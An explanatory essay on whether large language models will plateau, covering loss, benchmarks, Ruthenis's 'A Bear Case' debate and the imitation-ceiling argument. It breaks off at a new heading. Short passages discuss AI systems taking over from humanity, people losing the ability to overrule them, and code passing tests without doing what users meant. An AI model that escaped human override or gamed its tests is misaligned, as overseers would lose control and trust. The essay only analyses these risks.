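# Will large language models plateau because nobody understands what they are?

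## Language models, scaling and the meanings of "plateau"

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained first to predict the next piece of text, and then to follow instructions and do tasks. These models have kept improving since 2020 as companies have made them bigger and trained them longer. Some writers still think this improvement will not lead to general intelligence, because nobody knows what these systems are and so nobody can say exactly what is improving.

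Some of the doubters helped build the field. Before leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun argued that bigger LLMs alone would never reach human level, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. He has since started a company to build something else. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks an "age of scaling" ran from 2020 to 2025 and that an age of research has now replaced it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks existing techniques might be enough with some innovation, but sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

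### How a language model is made and used

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, explain prediction with the phrase "the cat jumped on the". Given this phrase, a model returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. It might give "table" 50%, "bed" 20% and "moon" 0.1%. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the numerical settings that fix the strength of its internal connections) so that the token that actually came next in the source text gets a slightly higher probability next time. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next token. Developers repeat this step over a very large collection of text during pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. A model trained on thousands of recipes and court judgments learns a good deal about cooking and law, because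 that knowledge helps it predict the next word.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a whole text, it is the average over all the tokens. Suppose a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With natural logarithms, the average loss is about 1.39. Perplexity is the same measure with the logarithm undone, here *e* to the power 1.39, or about 4. The model predicted as well as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better on both scales. Researchers use held-out text, which was not in the training data, so that memorizing does not help.

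Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards a language model's loss as the best single guide to where AI is going. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) treats prediction and compression as equivalent, since the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store it. OpenAI tests its models on private code from its own codebase. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, its 2022 model, and about 0.76 by the time models began to resolve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If those losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1. That drop looks small for the difference in ability between a chatbot and a research mathematician, which suggests that loss is hard to interpret.

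After pretraining, a model can continue text but often does little else reliably. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards it for good outputs. At first the rewards came mostly from people who rated answers, but when tasks are checkable, a program checks the answers instead. Developers might ask for a function that sorts a list, run each attempt on a few hundred lists, and adjust the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, says the Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1 model this way, by taking an earlier model, giving it hard problems, and training it to do more of whatever led to right answers. The method needs answers that a program can verify, such as proofs or code, so it mostly doesn't work for tasks like writing a business plan.

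A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Asked for 17 × 24, it might first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing intermediate steps and reading them back lets it do more computation on one problem. Test-time compute is the computation used while answering, as opposed to during training. A longer chain of thought uses more of it, and so does running the same model on a problem a hundred times and keeping the most common answer.

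An agent is a language model run in a loop. To repair a program, for example, the model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command, until the tests pass or the budget runs out. This can all happen without changing the model's parameters.

### What developers have scaled since 2020

Developers scaled up pretraining first. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. Carlini put the cost of the largest training run at a few tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and a few tens of millions five years later. Developers estimated what they would get for the money using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to predict a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data and the computation used to train it.

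From 2024, developers shifted their emphasis to training on checkable tasks and to longer chains of thought, which use more test-time compute. This produced "reasoning models" such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. The change shows up in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rises almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, breaks the index down by company and finds that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's pace of improvement had a similar doubling, but only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted the same kind of training later.

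Agents developed alongside reasoning models. People were already running models in loops in early 2023, with poor results. One measure of agents' progress is time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Epoch AI reports a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on the version maintained by METR, an independent evaluation group.

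Pretraining progress then picked up again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. The change in slope calls for a little caution, because OpenAI admits that its held-out test set is small and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact.

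"Scaling" has therefore meant different things in different years. Carlini recalled that in 2024 people were saying that no model would be much better than GPT-4. For a while they were partly right about pretraining at OpenAI, but progress continued through another method.

### Four things that could level off

A plateau is a lasting levelling-off of progress, and the word means little until one adds the measure.

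A plateau in *prediction loss* is the easiest to define. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use "flattening" to mean that loss stops falling as developers use more computation, and note that anyone can check whether this has happened. Not every sceptic expects it. In *A Bear Case* (2025), the best-known sceptical post, Thane Ruthenis accepts the scaling laws but objects that "they measure perplexity, not general intelligence".

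*Scores on tests* flatten all the time, often for mundane reasons. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects, on which random guessing earns 25%. The newsletter Understanding AI reports scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, which is why the scores flattened.

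*Generality* is ability on problems unlike any in the model's training data. Most people on both sides care about this one, and it is the hardest to measure. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate a weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls predictably with computation, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities appear as loss falls. They think the strong version is not falsifiable as it stands, because its supporters do not say in advance which abilities will appear or when. Sceptics who claim that generality has stopped growing likewise need to name the unfamiliar problems that models will keep failing.

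*Economic effect* is the change that models cause in output, prices and employment. It can keep growing long after models stop becoming more capable. In the plateau that Carlini imagines, models become cheaper and faster and are used in more products, while their abilities stay roughly the same.

An invented example shows how the meanings of "plateau" differ. A company sells three versions of a model for tax work. Version 2 is version 1 after long additional training on exam questions that a program can mark. Version 3 starts from a new, larger pretraining run.

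| Version | Prediction loss | Standard tax exam | Cases under a tax code passed after training | Offices paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 55% | 20% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 92% | 21% | 4,000 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 93% | 38% | 4,100 |

Between versions 1 and 2, loss and generality hardly improve, while exam scores and sales jump. Between versions 2 and 3, loss and generality improve a lot, but exam scores and sales hardly rise because version 2 already answers all the exam's sound questions correctly and nearly every office that wants such a tool has one. An investor and a researcher could therefore disagree about whether the company had hit a plateau in a given year, and both would be correct.

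Something like the first half of this happened at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that the progress of those years came almost entirely from training after pretraining. Anthropic's co-founder Kaplan (2026) published figures that show the gap between loss and capability in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki. GPT-4o and o3 have roughly equal loss but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index, as Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A model with lower loss can even be less capable. In *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, the Chinese blogger 极客慢生活 (2026) notes from the same figures that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against about 0.90)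 but also a lower capability score (137 against 149).

This holds for more than one company. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index still rose about half as fast over time as they did for the best such models overall (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%). All of this evidence compares loss with composite scores. It shows that scores can rise while loss stays the same, but it doesn't establish whether generality rose too.

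### AGI and human primacy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the ability to learn. Transformer illustrates the difference between human and machine learning with driving. Florida requires learners to complete 50 supervised hours, while the system in Waymo's driverless cars, which is not a language model, has covered more than 200 million miles. Language models have a related gap because developers normally freeze their parameters once training ends. Continual learning means acquiring lasting skills and knowledge after that point, and several of the sceptics think it is the missing ability.

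Other authors use different standards. Carlini asks whether models will do most or all economically useful cognitive tasks better than human experts. A model could meet this standard without learning the way a person does. Ruthenis tells readers who insist that today's models are already AGI to substitute "autonomous AI" or "transformative AI" for that term.

Human primacy is the condition in which people, and no other agent, decide what happens to humanity and can reverse what machines do. A bank that lets a model approve loans gives up no primacy so long as its staff can overrule the model and undo its decisions. If a country ran its courts, power grid and army through systems that nobody could overrule or switch off, its people would have lost primacy in those areas, even if the systems behaved well. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) raises control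 of humanity by AI in a passage about the concentration of power. The definition here deliberately excludes the case where a handful of people use obedient machines to rule everyone else, which would be a disaster but would leave humans with primacy.

### The argument in four steps

The case for a plateau has many versions. Most of them fit the following form.

1. Nobody has a fundamental understanding of what language models are.
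2. Without that understanding, developers can only push on measurable stand-ins for intelligence.
3. Those stand-ins come apart from generality.
4. So scaling will plateau short of AGI.

In the conclusion, "plateau" means a plateau in generality, so falling loss, record test scores and rising revenue do not directly refute the conclusion.

Premise 1 has support from unexpected sources. Pachocki writes that the various methods of modern AI mostly harness intelligence from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", meaning pretraining. More bluntly, *a bearish take on ai as a treat* says that "nobody knows what they're talking about" and that the industry is spending hundreds of billions of dollars on educated guesses, though it concedes that this has worked so far. That concession makes the rest of the argument harder to defend, and so does Pachocki's own forecast. According to the summary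 in Mowshowitz (2026), Pachocki expects in *An Alien Mind* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better successors, will arrive within a few years. A person can therefore grant that these systems are poorly understood and still expect no plateau, so the argument depends on its later steps.

The stand-ins in premise 2 are loss, test scores and the rewards in checkable tasks. They can understate or overstate a model's ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine an extremely capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite because it gives zero probability to every token with a Z in it. The sceptics worry that a model can score well without having the ability the score is meant to measure, and premise 3 amounts to the claim that developers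 are now paying for such scores.

Even if premise 3 is true, a plateau follows only if the separation between the stand-in and generality lasts, whatever developers try next. Progress on a loose stand-in could still bring some generality with it for years, just as a student who crams for an exam may learn some of the subject by accident. Carlini compares the claim to saying that nobody can reach the moon by building taller towers or better balloons. He observes that physics explains why towers and balloons fail, but no comparable law is known for language models. He adds that he still expects some fundamental obstacle but has no idea what it would be.

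People often pair this argument with a separate claim, that continued improvement in language models threatens human primacy. Either can be true without the other. Models might improve for decades while people keep the ability to check and reverse what they do, so that there is neither a plateau nor a loss of primacy. Or generality might plateau at a level that is already dangerous. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models, with more post-training, could become superhuman AI researchers even if nobody ever lowered perplexity again. Ruthenis expects language models to stall but takes little comfort from it, because he thinks someone will then find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and that by default everyone will be dead within a year.

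## The bear case as Thane Ruthenis set it out in 2025

Ruthenis posted *A Bear Case* on March 5, 2025 on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long argued about the dangers of AI. He called it a baseline prediction that he was not fully committed to, and in the comments he gave it a probability of about 80%. The post reports no experiments. In it, he explains why advances that impressed other people had not impressed him, and he predicts that future advances will be similar.

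### What the post predicts

Ruthenis expects pretraining to keep producing progress, but with steeply diminishing returns. He thinks the things that improve will "decouple" from what people mean when they call a model generally smarter. He cites Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good guide once people start aiming for it.

He took a similar view of training on checkable tasks. He expected it to turn models into reliable tools for certain fixed jobs, but thought they would fail at other jobs. He thought longer chains of thought might help in fields where no program can check the answer, but only by a fixed amount. He concluded that no known way of improving AI would be enough for AGI.

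He predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. He expected the pattern to continue with GPT-5.5 and GPT-6, even if OpenAI used roughly 1,000 and 10,000 times as much effective computation on them by 2029. ("Effective" computation counts better algorithms as well as more hardware.) By the 2030s, he thought, language models would be used as tools throughout the economy. A senior programmer might do the work of a whole team with their help, but no model would replace the senior programmer. Companies that laid off staff because they believed a model could do so would lose out to companies that didn't. He refused to predict when investors would lose faith, because the AI companies had plenty of money and believed their own publicity.

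### The observations behind it

He began with two new models. Some people had switched from Anthropic's Claude to Grok 3, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. GPT-4.5 was subtly better than GPT-4, mainly at writing and at handling emotions, and OpenAI was reportedly disappointed with it. Two models are weak evidence for a trend that is supposed to last until 2029, and he admits in a footnote that GPT-4.5 had slightly exceeded his expectations. The rest of the post matters more, because in it he tries to explain why improvements would be small.

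Ruthenis's main explanation is that a model's competence covers a set of separate points in the space of all problems, plus the immediate surroundings of each point. The points are problems whose solutions are in the training data. A model that has seen thousands of exercises about two trains approaching each other might solve the next one, but go wrong if one of the trains turns back halfway. On this view, models seem to generalize widely because people have a poor idea of what the training data contains. Ruthenis grants that models do generalize somewhat, though much less than people think. Many people call models' skill "jagged", since models are excellent at some things and hopeless at others, and defenders reply that people are like that too. Ruthenis thinks this reply fails, because a model can succeed at one task and fail at a very similar task in the same field, when any person who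 could do the first could do the second.

This picture is hard to test. Nobody can check a model's new success against all of its training data, so a sceptic can always suppose that the data contained something similar. Failures on easy variants of familiar problems are better evidence for this picture, and Ruthenis relied on them more heavily later in the year.

He also thinks that users do some of the work they credit to the model. He calls this eisegesis, reading one's own ideas into a text. Suppose a researcher asks a model for eight possible directions and pursues the one that looks promising. Picking one option out of eight takes only three bits of information, but the value of the whole exchange may depend on those bits. Ruthenis says that a model left alone picks the good idea no more often than chance. He notes that this had looked easy to fix since GPT-3.5, perhaps since GPT-2,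 but that nobody had fixed it.

A pleasant personality can mislead people in a similar way. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, people reported that it felt much smarter, but Ruthenis suspected that only its manner had changed. Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, had misled him too. Every sentence seemed insightful at first, but once he got used to its phrasing, he found the usual padding.

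For Ruthenis, real agency means staying on target even when a task becomes far more complicated than the templates the agent has memorized. He thought language models were about as bad at this as in the days of GPT-3.5. Coding agents broke down once a program became complex enough, and game-playing agents got stuck in loops and escaped by accident. In his view, newer models had more templates, so people took longer to notice the weakness.

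Ruthenis also had to explain the rising test scores. Before he looked at METR's time-horizon study, he guessed that something about it would make the models look more capable than they are. The answers might be in the training data, the tasks might be unusually simple, the instructions might give hints, or the working environment might be unrealistically tidy. METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work confirmed the last guess. A tidy environment leaves few ways to go wrong, so it removes the complexity that he thinks defeats these models. This is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a measure of usefulness at work, but models could still be improving at untidy work from a lower base.

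Ruthenis's underlying argument is that if models had any real generality, even AutoGPT, an agent of the simplest kind from early 2023, would have brought it out. He takes the growing effort that companies put into supporting software and special training as strong evidence that the models have no such generality.

### Doubts, an exception and a bad ending

Ruthenis accuses believers in language models of wanting them to be a bigger deal than they are. He also admits that he and many LessWrong readers badly want these models not to lead to AGI, because they expect AGI to kill everyone. He thinks people like him overcorrect for that wish and end up believing hype. But in a footnote he acknowledges "nagging doubts" about whether he is explaining away the evidence after all. When a commenter warned that bias affects both camps, he agreed that the situation was roughly symmetrical and said that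 his own experience with models decided the question for him.

Ruthenis did not expect longer chains of thought to solve mathematics, although he thought models would probably beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2025. If mathematics were solved, he wrote, he would not know how to estimate the consequences, and his other predictions might no longer hold.

Ruthenis called his outlook "fairly optimistic" because it gave humanity more time than the AI companies' forecasts did. He guessed that AGI was 5 to 15 years away, since he thought only a few insights were missing. Those insights might amount to a small change to today's language models or to something completely different. He still expected that, by default, they would lead to catastrophe within a year.

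Several commenters who shared his doubts about language models objected to that last step. Thomas Kwa, who was working on METR's study, pointed out that a takeover within a year would require as much progress in that year as in all the years before it. He estimated that AI would have to start improving about eight times faster than before. By his reading of the historical data, the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had less than doubled the rate at which loss fell. Another example of gradual progress in the thread was a public contest to train a small language model quickly, in which 21 modest innovations together cut the training time fifteenfold.

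Ruthenis answered that he was talking about designs. Just as nobody invented the airplane by gradually improving carriages, he expected AGI to come from a neglected line of research. He accepted that performance might rise smoothly while one design replaced another, and he declined to argue about how fast progress would be afterwards. So the post's most alarming claim depends on a view about speed that nobody defends in the post or the thread.

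### Replies in the comments

One reader asked what would change his mind. Ruthenis listed several things:

- models that suggest useful hypotheses in his own field, the mathematical theory of agents
- competent people taking direction from models about business or research, rather than giving it
- a model that plays a game like Pokémon well without training for it
- a good score on the "Millennium Prize Benchmark", meaning the famous problems that carry a $1 million prize each
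- agents that build large programs for new problems without help
- reasoning skills that spread in ways he finds frightening

A commenter objected that this amounted to promising to change his mind once models were AGI, with no intermediate steps. Ruthenis replied, "Valid complaint, honestly." He had mainly wanted to show that his view could turn out false, and he expected any real change of mind to come from an observation or argument he could not yet name.

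Another commenter defended him, arguing that experts once thought chess or the Turing test (passing for human in conversation) would require general intelligence, and machines managed both without it. A model could therefore pass some of these tests and still fall short of AGI. That is fair, but it also weakens the tests, and the same commenter conceded that people might then not see AGI coming until the last moment. At least one item on the list is now open to dispute, because OpenAI's agents resolved a Millennium problem about fluid flow in September 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

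In the most useful exchange, Ruthenis and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that the ability to stay on course through long tasks was what mattered, but disagreed about whether models were acquiring it. Ruthenis argued that even mathematics is only partly checkable. A program can verify that a proof is correct, but not that a conjecture is useful or that a subproblem deserves attention. Ruthenis therefore expected training on proofs to produce models that prove theorems quickly but have no research taste. Programming has the same problem, because code can pass its tests without doing what the user meant.

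Kokotajlo replied that long problems would teach taste indirectly. A model can prove a list of short lemmas without any sense of which lemmas matter, but it would need that sense to prove theorems that take months of exploration. Ruthenis objected that reinforcement learning can only reward successes that a model sometimes produces. If a proof needs ten good choices in a row, a model that gets each one right 10% of the time will succeed once in ten billion attempts, too rarely for training to begin. At 50% per choice, it will succeed about once in a thousand attempts, and training becomes practical.

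The obvious remedy is to start with easy problems and gradually lengthen them, as Kokotajlo expected companies to do. Another commenter added that even a tiny model, with 70 million parameters, solves a surprising share of competition mathematics problems if it gets 10,000 tries at each, so successes are less rare than one might think. Ruthenis predicted that the gradual approach would "somehow not work" beyond a certain problem length. He believes that a model represents a problem as an overlap of memorized templates, and that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model already has. Most of his case against reinforcement learning depends on this view.

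Another objection, to the argument from AutoGPT, was that failing to bring out an ability does not prove it is absent. The commenter cited a study called s1, in which 1,000 worked examples were enough to make an existing model reason at length, something clever instructions had never achieved. A similar trick might bring out agency. Ruthenis answered that reasoning had shown early signs, since telling a model to think step by step raised its scores almost at once, whereas nobody had found an instruction that did the same for agency. But he admitted that the next "dumb trick" might work, and said this possibility accounted for most of his remaining 20%. His concession weakens the AutoGPT argument, which then rests on the assumption that early signs of agency would have appeared by now.

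Others defended loss as a measure of intelligence. They argued that thoughtful writing is a product of planning and reflection, so a model that predicts it well enough must be doing something similar. Ruthenis agreed that this holds for perfect prediction. But he said that long before that point, a model can lower its loss more easily by learning more facts, and that developers will run out of data and computation before reaching it. One commenter thought that learning general rules was usually the easier way to lower loss, and noted that models learn an approximate method of addition instead of memorizing every sum. Neither measured how much of the reduction in loss comes from facts and how much from rules.

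The best answer to the charge of eisegesis came from a researcher who had tested each generation of models on the real job of turning rough notes into proofs. The models from 2022 to 2024 were useless for it. Claude 3.7 could answer questions about the notes, and the stronger version of Claude 4 could sometimes extend an argument a step or two beyond them. The researcher accepted that readers supply some of the meaning, but argued that their imagination cannot explain all those correct formulas. Ruthenis said he would have expected this kind of improvement and would worry when models began to produce and develop new ideas by themselves. He also acknowledged that he might have misjudged the trend, and that models could be superhumanly good with ideas by 2030.

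### Four scenarios

In a September comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis called the rapid progress "indisputable" but said he was more sure than ever that language models would not scale to AGI. He still put the chance that they would transform or destroy the world at about 20%.

By early October he had put a more careful version of his view online. It starts from a feeling that language models are "sleepwalking", responding to a blend of similar problems from their training instead of the problem they were given. They had miscounted the letters in "strawberry", got 9.8 − 9.11 wrong, and given the stock answer to an altered version of a well-known riddle about a surgeon. He says each new model gets the famous examples right but fails on new ones. A person can solve such puzzles in a minute or two, so a model that can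 handle hours of skilled work should solve them easily.

He then divided the possible futures by whether models would ever "wake up" and, if they didn't, whether they could automate research on language models.

| Scenario | Language models | What he expects | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already awake | The best ones are already generally intelligent | Steady progress to far beyond human ability | 5% |
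| Impending awakening | They are not, but further development of the same kind will get them there | A sudden jump, possibly well before 2030 | 10% |
| Sleepwalking singularity | They never get there, but can automate research on language models | A fast run to a strange and powerful endpoint short of AGI | 5% |
| Dead to the world | They never get there and cannot automate that research | Useful tools, with people still setting the pace | 80% |

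Ruthenis gave language models roughly a 15% chance of becoming generally intelligent, though he said he would not stand by the exact numbers. The categories are also somewhat imprecise, because the 80% includes versions of the sleepwalking singularity in which the endpoint is disappointing.

In the sleepwalking singularity, the least familiar of these ideas, agents advance research on language models even though they often go astray. Much of this research can be scored automatically, by checking whether the loss went down, so the agents could make progress as long as software discarded their failures and ran them again. Ruthenis imagined an end product that has an even chance of doing a thousand years of familiar human work within hours, but fails at simple subtraction and never has a new idea. He thought it might still be able to kill everyone, though he would bet against it.

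In the new version, Ruthenis was no less worried about AGI from sources other than language models. In March he had guessed that it would take 5 to 15 years, but now he found even ten implausibly long. He could not rule out that somebody had already made the breakthrough. He suggested that such breakthroughs have a constant chance of arriving each year, so a long wait without one doesn't mean that the next is any closer. He also doubted a popular safety plan in which each generation of models would help to align the next, meaning to make it want what people want. He expected the plan to fail in every scenario where language models take off. If they didn't take off, the plan would not matter for them, and some other kind of AI would be the danger.

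### Why mathematics lost its place as an exception

In the October version, Ruthenis now argued that language models could automate formal mathematics in all four scenarios, including the one where they are dead to the world. He used "formal mathematics" to mean proving or disproving statements already stated precisely. He imagined a model doing a decade of a mathematician's work in hours.

Ruthenis thought a model could, without general intelligence, prove theorems that would take a person ten years. A person working that long on a theorem has to invent concepts and develop a feel for them, partly, he thought, because human memory is so limited. People can hold only about seven things in mind at once and can learn only a small part of mathematics in a lifetime. A model can keep a very long argument in context and draw on a far wider range of known results, so it may recall an obscure theorem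 where a person would have to invent something. As models get bigger, they can solve more problems this way without needing a new idea. He considered inventing probability theory or quantum mechanics a different kind of achievement, and he saw no sign that models were getting closer to it.

Some of this was already in the March post, which separated verifying a conjecture from finding one worth verifying. Ruthenis also linked to his older comments to show that he was not changing his criteria after the fact. He remained unsure how automated proof would affect the world. An industry that builds physical prototypes because mathematicians are slow and expensive might switch to calculating dozens of designs a day. Researchers in a field without settled foundations could try one formal definition after another and keep whichever led to interesting theorems. AI research might also speed up. So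 the warning that solved mathematics could upset his other predictions still has some force.

But he now treats mathematical success as much weaker evidence of general intelligence. In March, a good score on the Millennium problems was on his list of things that would change his mind. By October, a model could prove a famous conjecture and still be consistent with the scenario he gave an 80% chance. To count against that scenario, it would have to come up with a fruitful new concept or a new branch of mathematics, and no program can check for that.

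## Rival accounts of what a language model is

Ruthenis's forecast depends on his view of a language model as a set of memorized solutions, each of which extends only a little way to similar problems. Other writers view these models differently and so expect different things from larger ones. They describe a language model as an imitator of people, a cultural technology like a library, a bundle of fitted patterns, or a general learner that builds models of the world because they help it predict.

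### An imitator of human text

The simplest account is that a language model copies people. Pretraining favors whatever a person wrote next, so the model writes what a person would probably have written. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made one of the best-known objections to this account. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argued that predicting text is harder than producing it.

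A commenter on the LessWrong post who works in biology defended the account with the example of asking a model for code that implements an obscure, modified algorithm. The commenter argued that calling the model a "token predictor" doesn't help predict whether it will succeed, but thinking of it as an imitator suggests that it will probably fail, because the code would differ from anything likely to be in its internet training data.

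If models are imitators, larger ones will copy better until they match the best human writers, and then stop improving. In the same comments, Yudkowsky rejected this reasoning, which he paraphrased as the claim that training on human text "can't make them get any smarter than the text they're imitating".

One version of this argument is a theorem. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, imagine *k* experts who all face the same questions, and a model that learns their pooled answers perfectly. The model then gives each answer the average of the probabilities that the experts give it. If *R* is the expected reward for answering, it follows that

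R(model) = [R(expert 1) + … + R(expert k)] / k

A model that perfectly copies a group of experts gets the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score. If one chess player finds the best move in 60% of positions and another in 40%, a model that copies each of them half the time finds it in 50%.

The theorem implies a limit on real models only under three assumptions, each of which can fail: that text shows only what its writers could do unaided, that a model draws its answers at random from what it has learned, and that copying is its only training.

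### Three cases against the ceiling

Text often shows more skill than its writers had. Suppose a mathematician spends a month looking for a function that makes an inequality work, discards thirty candidates, and then writes "Consider the function *f*(*x*) = *x* log *x* − *x*". Writing that line takes seconds once the search is over. A reader who wants to predict the line from the theorem alone has to do the search or find a substitute for it.

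Yudkowsky gives the example of a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The writer might have picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model given "8633" has to factor it to predict what comes next. Yudkowsky doesn't expect models to manage this for large primes, but the example shows that a predictor may need an ability that the writer never used.

Other texts record things their writers observed. The results section of a scientific paper reports the outcome of an experiment, which perhaps nobody could have predicted. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives the example of a doctor's notes on a bat farmer with a cough. The doctor only had to write down that the patient developed a fever, but a model needs some theory of the disease to predict the fever reliably.

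These examples show that pretraining keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level, but not that any model will get there. One LessWrong critic saw no reason to think that current designs could ever predict so well with a realistic model size and amount of data. Another pointed out that we can infer very little about what a trained system will do from what its loss function would reward in principle. Both objections are fair, but neither refutes Yudkowsky's argument, which was only against a supposed limit.

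In the second case, the model no longer draws its answers at random. Zhang and colleagues trained three small transformers on chess games from Lichess, using only players rated no higher than 1000 for the first model, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. The training data contained the moves as text and the result of each game, but not the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

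The results depended on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. At a temperature of 1, it chooses tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Near zero, it almost always chooses the most probable one. At this low setting, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from.

A kind of majority vote explains the result. Suppose a hundred weak players reach the same position. Forty find the right move, and the other sixty split evenly among twelve different blunders. A model that picks one of these players' moves at random is right 40% of the time, while a model that takes the most common move is always right. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some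 positions.

The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed 1500. Voting helps only when people make different mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the stronger group. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who sometimes errs at random, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated player in more than random errors. So voting raises the limit on a model's performance but does not remove it. The researchers warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert could not.

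In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two more ways a model can outperform its sources. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew some of them, and trained GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. Voting also worked in this experiment. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, the model still answered over 80% of questions correctly.

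Voting fails when most people share the same misconception, but a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here *r* is how well an expert answers a given question, *g* is the probability that this expert is the one writing about it, and E is the average over the questions in the test. In other words, the experts who know a subject better must tend to write more about it. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, which helps explain how one chatbot can discuss both law and cryptography competently.

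The last way is to combine knowledge. Suppose one expert writes that the composer Aldo was born in the town of Brin, and another writes that Brin is in Corvia. Neither knows that Aldo was born in Corvia, but a model trained on both could work it out. Abreu and colleagues argue that this can happen when a rule for combining facts is simpler than memorizing every combination. They report that their experiments confirm the conditions for all three ways. Combining matters most for the ceiling because it produces answers that no single source could give, though the component facts must still be in the data.

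A model trained by reinforcement learning doesn't need to copy anyone. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and being rewarded for winning. The imitation argument doesn't apply to it, because it had no human games to imitate, and Zhang and colleagues note that it far surpassed Stockfish, the previous champion program. Training on checkable tasks works similarly. The model is rewarded for a proof that passes the checker, whether or not any mathematician would have written it.

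AlphaZero's success doesn't automatically carry over to language models, because AlphaZero isn't one and every game of chess has a clear result. Ruthenis's objection that training can only reinforce what a model already sometimes gets right also still stands. But that objection is about how far a model can explore, and the limit it implies isn't specifically tied to human ability.

A LessWrong commenter attributes a stronger version of the imitator account to LeCun. A model learned to predict text that people wrote, but when it writes a long answer, it has to continue its own text. If it wrongly writes that a chess queen is off the board, it continues as if that were true, and its text becomes less and less like its training data. If each token carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal mistake, an answer of 1,000 tokens would avoid one 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens would avoid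 one about once in 22,000 attempts.

This calculation assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. That was reasonable in 2023, and the commenter described how ChatGPT kept defending illegal chess moves. But people also write down wrong thoughts and then correct them, and training on checkable tasks rewards a model for doing the same, since only the final answer is graded. Agents now complete long tasks, which is good evidence that models recover often enough. The imitation ceiling still limits models that learn only by copying, but developers stopped relying on copying alone years ago.

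### A cultural technology

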